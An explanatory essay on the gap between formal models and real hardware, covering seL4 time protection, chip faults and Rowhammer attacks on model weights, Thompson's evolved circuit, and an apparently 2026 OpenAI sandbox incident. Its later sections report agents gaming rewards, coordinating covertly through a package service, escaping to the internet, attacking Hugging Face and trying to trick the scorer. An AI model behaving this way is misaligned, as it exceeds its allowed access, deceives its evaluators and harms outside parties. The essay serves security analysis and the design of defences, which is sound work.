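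*Time Protection*, a 2018 proposal, suggests that operating systems should separate programs in time as they already do in memory. *Time Protection* (2018) doesn't require anyone to predict how long an operation takes, as a timed automaton would. The aim is that nothing one program does can change how fast another runs. Programs belong to security domains, and the kernel takes four measures to separate them:

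- When the processor switches to another domain, the kernel clears the caches and other hidden state inside the processor core.
- It divides the larger caches outside the core, so that different domains use different parts.
- Clearing takes longer if the previous program changed a lot of data, so the kernel always waits for the longest possible time. If clearing can take from 10 to 50 microseconds, the next program always starts after 50.
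- Each domain gets its own copy of the kernel, because the kernel's code and data leave traces in the caches too.

Tests on Arm and x86 processors showed that these measures had little overhead and were mostly effective. But those processors kept some hidden state that no available instruction could clear, such as records used for guessing what a program will do next. A more detailed model would have described this leak without closing it. Nils Wistoff and colleagues therefore gave an open-source processor a new instruction that resets all the hidden state and takes a fixed minimum time. The instruction needed 0.4 per cent more silicon, took no longer than clearing the main data cache, and closed every known timing channel of this type on that processor.

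*Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) argues that time protection should be provable for hardware that meets a suitable contract. The proof would turn a question about time into one about storage. If two domains never share any hardware state, neither can affect the other's speed, however long each operation takes.

Buckley and colleagues found this hard to make precise, because the order of the memory accesses still matters. They replace the unknown sequence of accesses with the set of all addresses that the program or kernel might touch. If the kernel reads one entry of a table, the set can include the whole table. They then show that no sequence of accesses within the set can affect another domain, provided that the set stays inside the domain's own share of memory. The set can be much larger than necessary without weakening the result, because the proof covers every sequence, including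 the one the real chip produces.

Their theorem shows that time protection holds if the kernel keeps to these sets and the hardware meets certain requirements. In 2023 they were still repairing the existing seL4 proofs, which run to well over a million lines, to fit the changed kernel. The work assumes a single processor core and domains that never communicate. It leaves out competition for the links between cores, and leaks through temperature, power use and radio emissions. According to seL4's list of assumptions in September 2026, the confidentiality proof still didn't cover timing channels.

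Engineers therefore have a processor that closes the known channels and a good plan for proving that it does, but they don't have a finished proof for the kernel that people use. The missing proof matters most where untrusted code runs on the same processor as programs that handle secrets, as may happen when a company runs AI agents in sandboxes on shared servers.

### Chips that give wrong answers

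seL4's list also assumes that the hardware works, and its developers note that the proofs no longer apply if a cosmic ray changes a bit of memory. On a single computer this is a minor worry. Large AI training runs use so many chips that rare faults become routine.

The worst faults for a guarantee are silent data corruptions, in which a chip gives a wrong result without signalling an error. *Cores that don't count* (2021), by Hochschild and colleagues at Google, reports a few such defective processor cores per several thousand machines. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 language models covers 54 days of training on up to 16,384 graphics chips. It lists 419 unexpected interruptions and attributes six of them to silent data corruption. That is one every nine days, or roughly one per 400 years of operation for a single chip. Meta counted only the cases it detected, so the true number may be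 higher.

During training, the chips combine their results at each step, so one chip's error can enter the weights that all of them use. Later training may correct a small error. When people use the finished model, a wrong multiplication normally affects one reply, but an error in a stored weight can affect every reply until someone reloads the weights. Faults are harder to count at this stage because a user who gets a strange answer from a language model has little reason to suspect the chip.

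The damage depends heavily on which bit changes. In a common 16-bit floating-point format, a weight of 0.5 can change like this:

| Bit that flips | New value of the weight |
|---|---|
| Last digit | 0.50049 |
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Highest bit of the exponent | 32,768 |

The first change is no worse than ordinary rounding, but the last can ruin the network. A robustness certificate for the network with a weight of 0.5 does not apply to the network with a weight of 32,768, because the two networks are different functions.

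Attackers can also flip bits deliberately. In software models of memory, reading one location leaves the others unchanged, but in dense memory chips certain patterns of access disturb neighbouring rows, an effect known as Rowhammer. In *GPUHammer* (2025), Lin, Qu and Saileshwar demonstrated the effect in the memory of an Nvidia graphics card. By flipping a single bit, they reduced the accuracy of image classifiers from about 80 per cent to less than 1 per cent. Nvidia advised customers to turn on error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits so that the hardware can repair a single flip. Error correction slowed the networks in the paper's tests by up to about 10 per cent.

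A proof can allow for faults if the model includes them. For example, three chips could do the same calculation, and the system could use the majority result. If each chip errs independently with a probability of one in a million, the chance that at least two err is about 3 in a trillion. The proof would then cover any single fault, and the adequacy claim would be that two faults almost never coincide.

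The assumption that faults are independent is reasonable for cosmic rays but not for every defect. If one faulty chip does the calculation three times, it may make the same mistake each time, so the copies need to run on different chips. An attacker would try to cause faults in several copies at once. Better models therefore give good protection against accidents, but the guarantee against deliberate bit flips is only as good as the evidence about what an attacker can do to the memory.

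### Thompson's evolved circuit

A circuit can also depart from its model when every part works and nobody is attacking it. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, used artificial evolution to design a circuit on a real chip, a field-programmable gate array. This kind of chip is a grid of logic cells, and software can set what the cells do and how they connect. The circuit described in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) used only a 10-by-10 corner of the grid, which took 1,800 bits to configure.

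The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone and hold its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip. A clock would have made the task easy by timing the waves. A signal passed through a cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, while the waves took at least 20,000 times as long to repeat, and many people thought the task was impossible.

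Thompson started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. A computer loaded each string onto the chip, played ten half-second tones and scored the string by the difference between the average output voltages for the two frequencies. It bred the next generation mostly from the strings with higher scores, with a few random changes in each new string. At first no circuit could do the task. After about 4,100 generations the output looked perfect. The whole experiment ran for 5,000 generations and took two to three weeks.

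To find out how the circuit worked, Thompson fixed the outputs of as many cells as he could without affecting its behaviour. Only 32 cells mattered. Some of them had no connected path to the circuit's output, yet the circuit performed worse when he fixed them. One such cell was essential, although its output was not connected to anything. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, neither of which is included in the chip's logic diagram.

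The circuit also depended on temperature. During evolution the chip stayed within 5 degrees of 31°C, and the circuit worked perfectly throughout that range. The output for one of the tones was no longer steady at 43°C, with a 60-watt light bulb beside the chip, or at 23.5°C, with the laboratory windows open on a cool evening.

Thompson worried that the circuit might fail on another chip, but the test in his paper used a different region of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7 per cent there. Another circuit from the final population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. The evidence shows that the circuit depended on a particular patch of silicon, though further evolution could easily overcome this. It doesn't show that the circuit worked on only one chip, as people often say when they retell the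 story.

### Why a search leaves the model behind

Engineers who design digital circuits restrict how the parts interact. For example, a clock can make each part wait until the signals from the others have settled. These restrictions make the logic diagram an accurate model of the chip. In terms of the adequacy claim, engineers choose a design D for which B(D) ⊆ B(M), even if a less restricted design would be faster or smaller.

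Thompson's search selected circuits by their measured scores, which did not depend on whether the circuits agreed with the logic diagram. A configuration that used stray coupling could score as well as any other if it separated the tones. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* notes that circuits tested in the real world can exploit stable features of their surroundings that no experimenter specified. In the paper's experiment, evolution was supposed to produce an oscillator, which generates its own regular signal, but one circuit instead picked up radio signals from nearby computers.

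A more detailed model would hardly have helped Thompson. He explains that designing such a circuit on paper would require equations for the interactions between every piece of metal and silicon, which isn't practical. He proposed instead to score each circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a circuit that relied on the peculiarities of one chip would score badly. This might produce circuits that work on most chips, but the evidence would come from tests, and Thompson said success was not certain. An engineer who needed a proof would have to bring back the clock and the other restrictions.

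The lesson applies only weakly to a network's weights. Training adjusts the weights using a formula for how the error changes, and doesn't alter the chip's wiring. On a digital chip, stray coupling makes no difference unless it changes a bit. Developers also usually run the same weights on many chips, which has much the same effect as Thompson's plan. A network could in principle come to rely on how its results are rounded, but Szász and colleagues had to build such networks deliberately.

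The comparison is much closer for AI agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for completing a task, however it does so. The agent acts in a real software environment, which may allow things its builders never intended. OpenAI describes an agent that had to publish a post on a test website and make it show a particular update time. The website had no way to set this time. The agent discovered its browser had administrator rights, used them to change the time, and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the model that later drove the attack on Hugging Face.

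Like Thompson's score, the reward depended on the result, not on whether the designers had intended the method. But Thompson's circuit needed more evolution to work perfectly even in another part of the chip, whereas an agent can learn a general habit of looking for unintended tools and apply it in an environment it has never seen.

### The sandbox and the package service

The July 2026 attack began in a sandbox where OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account. Each agent ran in its own isolated environment, without access to the internet. Agents sometimes need to install software packages, so OpenAI allowed them to connect to an internal service that supplied packages and could fetch them from the internet. OpenAI had tested and validated this arrangement, but the service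 could do more than supply packages:

| Connection | Intended use | What else it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Agents to the package service | Requesting packages | Leaving notes for other agents |
| Package service to the internet | Fetching packages | Reaching other websites on an agent's behalf |

OpenAI's technical report adds that when the agents first exchanged notes, in May, they used the shared credentials that OpenAI had given them for installing packages and exploited no vulnerability. A package service with no bugs would therefore still have let supposedly isolated agents communicate. The agents did have to exploit bugs to get onto the internet through the service.

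A verified kernel alone would not have prevented this. The integrity theorem for seL4 requires that isolated components have no write access to one another, and seL4's developers stress that the kernel gives strong security only in a correctly configured system. If the configuration lets every agent write to a shared service, a correct kernel will allow those writes.

OpenAI discovered the problem slowly. The first note appeared on 12 May. By 26 May agents had reached the internet, and around that time an internal team noticed some of the activity. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that the evaluation didn't need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' heavy use crashed the service. OpenAI then blocked the vulnerability it had identified, rebuilt the service and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. The next day agents got back onto the internet through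 a different vulnerability, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI didn't connect its agents to that attack until 20 July.

The repair in early July fixed a bug but left the model of the sandbox largely unchanged. The service was still a trusted supplier of packages with its own connection to the internet, so the agents needed only one more bug.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what Wijk and Cotra, of the evaluation organisation METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, found in a total of six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. According to Greenblatt's summary, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the unsanctioned channel. They found a way to cheat on every task within four hours, then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting it. OpenAI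 reports that much of this effort was pointless. The agents had read a public version of the scoring program that checked how an agent had found its answer, but OpenAI's own version did not check this.

The search was most intense on tasks that seemed impossible to solve in the intended way. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Ordinary tests of a sandbox may therefore not show what happens when an agent has a great deal of time and no legitimate way to succeed.

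### A more cautious model of the sandbox

A sandbox monitors what a program does and blocks whatever breaks the rules. Kang and Kim point out that this confines the program only if every path out passes through the monitor. Testing each component separately may not show whether every path does, because that depends on the whole network.

One way to answer it is to assume the worst about every component. Suppose that an agent can take over anything it can connect to, and can then use all of that component's connections. A verifier only has to look for a chain of connections from the agent to the internet, which a computer can do quickly even for thousands of components. OpenAI's original design fails this check immediately:

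agent → package service → internet.

An engineer could have found this path without knowing about any vulnerabilities. To pass the check, the engineer could copy approved packages into a separate store with no internet connection, but agents would then lose access to any package that nobody had approved in advance. The hardware would also have to make the store read-only to stop agents leaving notes there. Because the model allows agents to do far more than most really could, the check would reject some designs that are safe in practice.

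OpenAI's changes go in this direction. It removed the package service from these environments, and its new design assumes that attackers may take over any single program, service or machine. The design bars high-risk programs from even indirect access to the open internet and uses separate layers of controls to enforce the restrictions. One event during the attack suggests that such layers can help. On 9 July an agent that had gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to reach the internet, and OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent got out only by going through the package service.

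The cautious model still depends on an accurate map of the connections, and the map can go out of date. OpenAI warns that establishing a security guarantee once isn't enough, because apparently unrelated changes over days or weeks can combine to open a gap. Engineers would have to repeat the check whenever the network changed, using the current settings rather than the original design. OpenAI also plans to have its own models attack its research environments regularly. These attacks can reveal a connection missing from the map, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the map is complete.

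Some connections wouldn't appear on a network map. Two agents in separate sandboxes may run on the same processor and share its cache. They might then be able to signal to each other by timing their reads, without sending anything over the network. To rule this out, the model has to include the processor's hidden state, as the unfinished work on time protection does.
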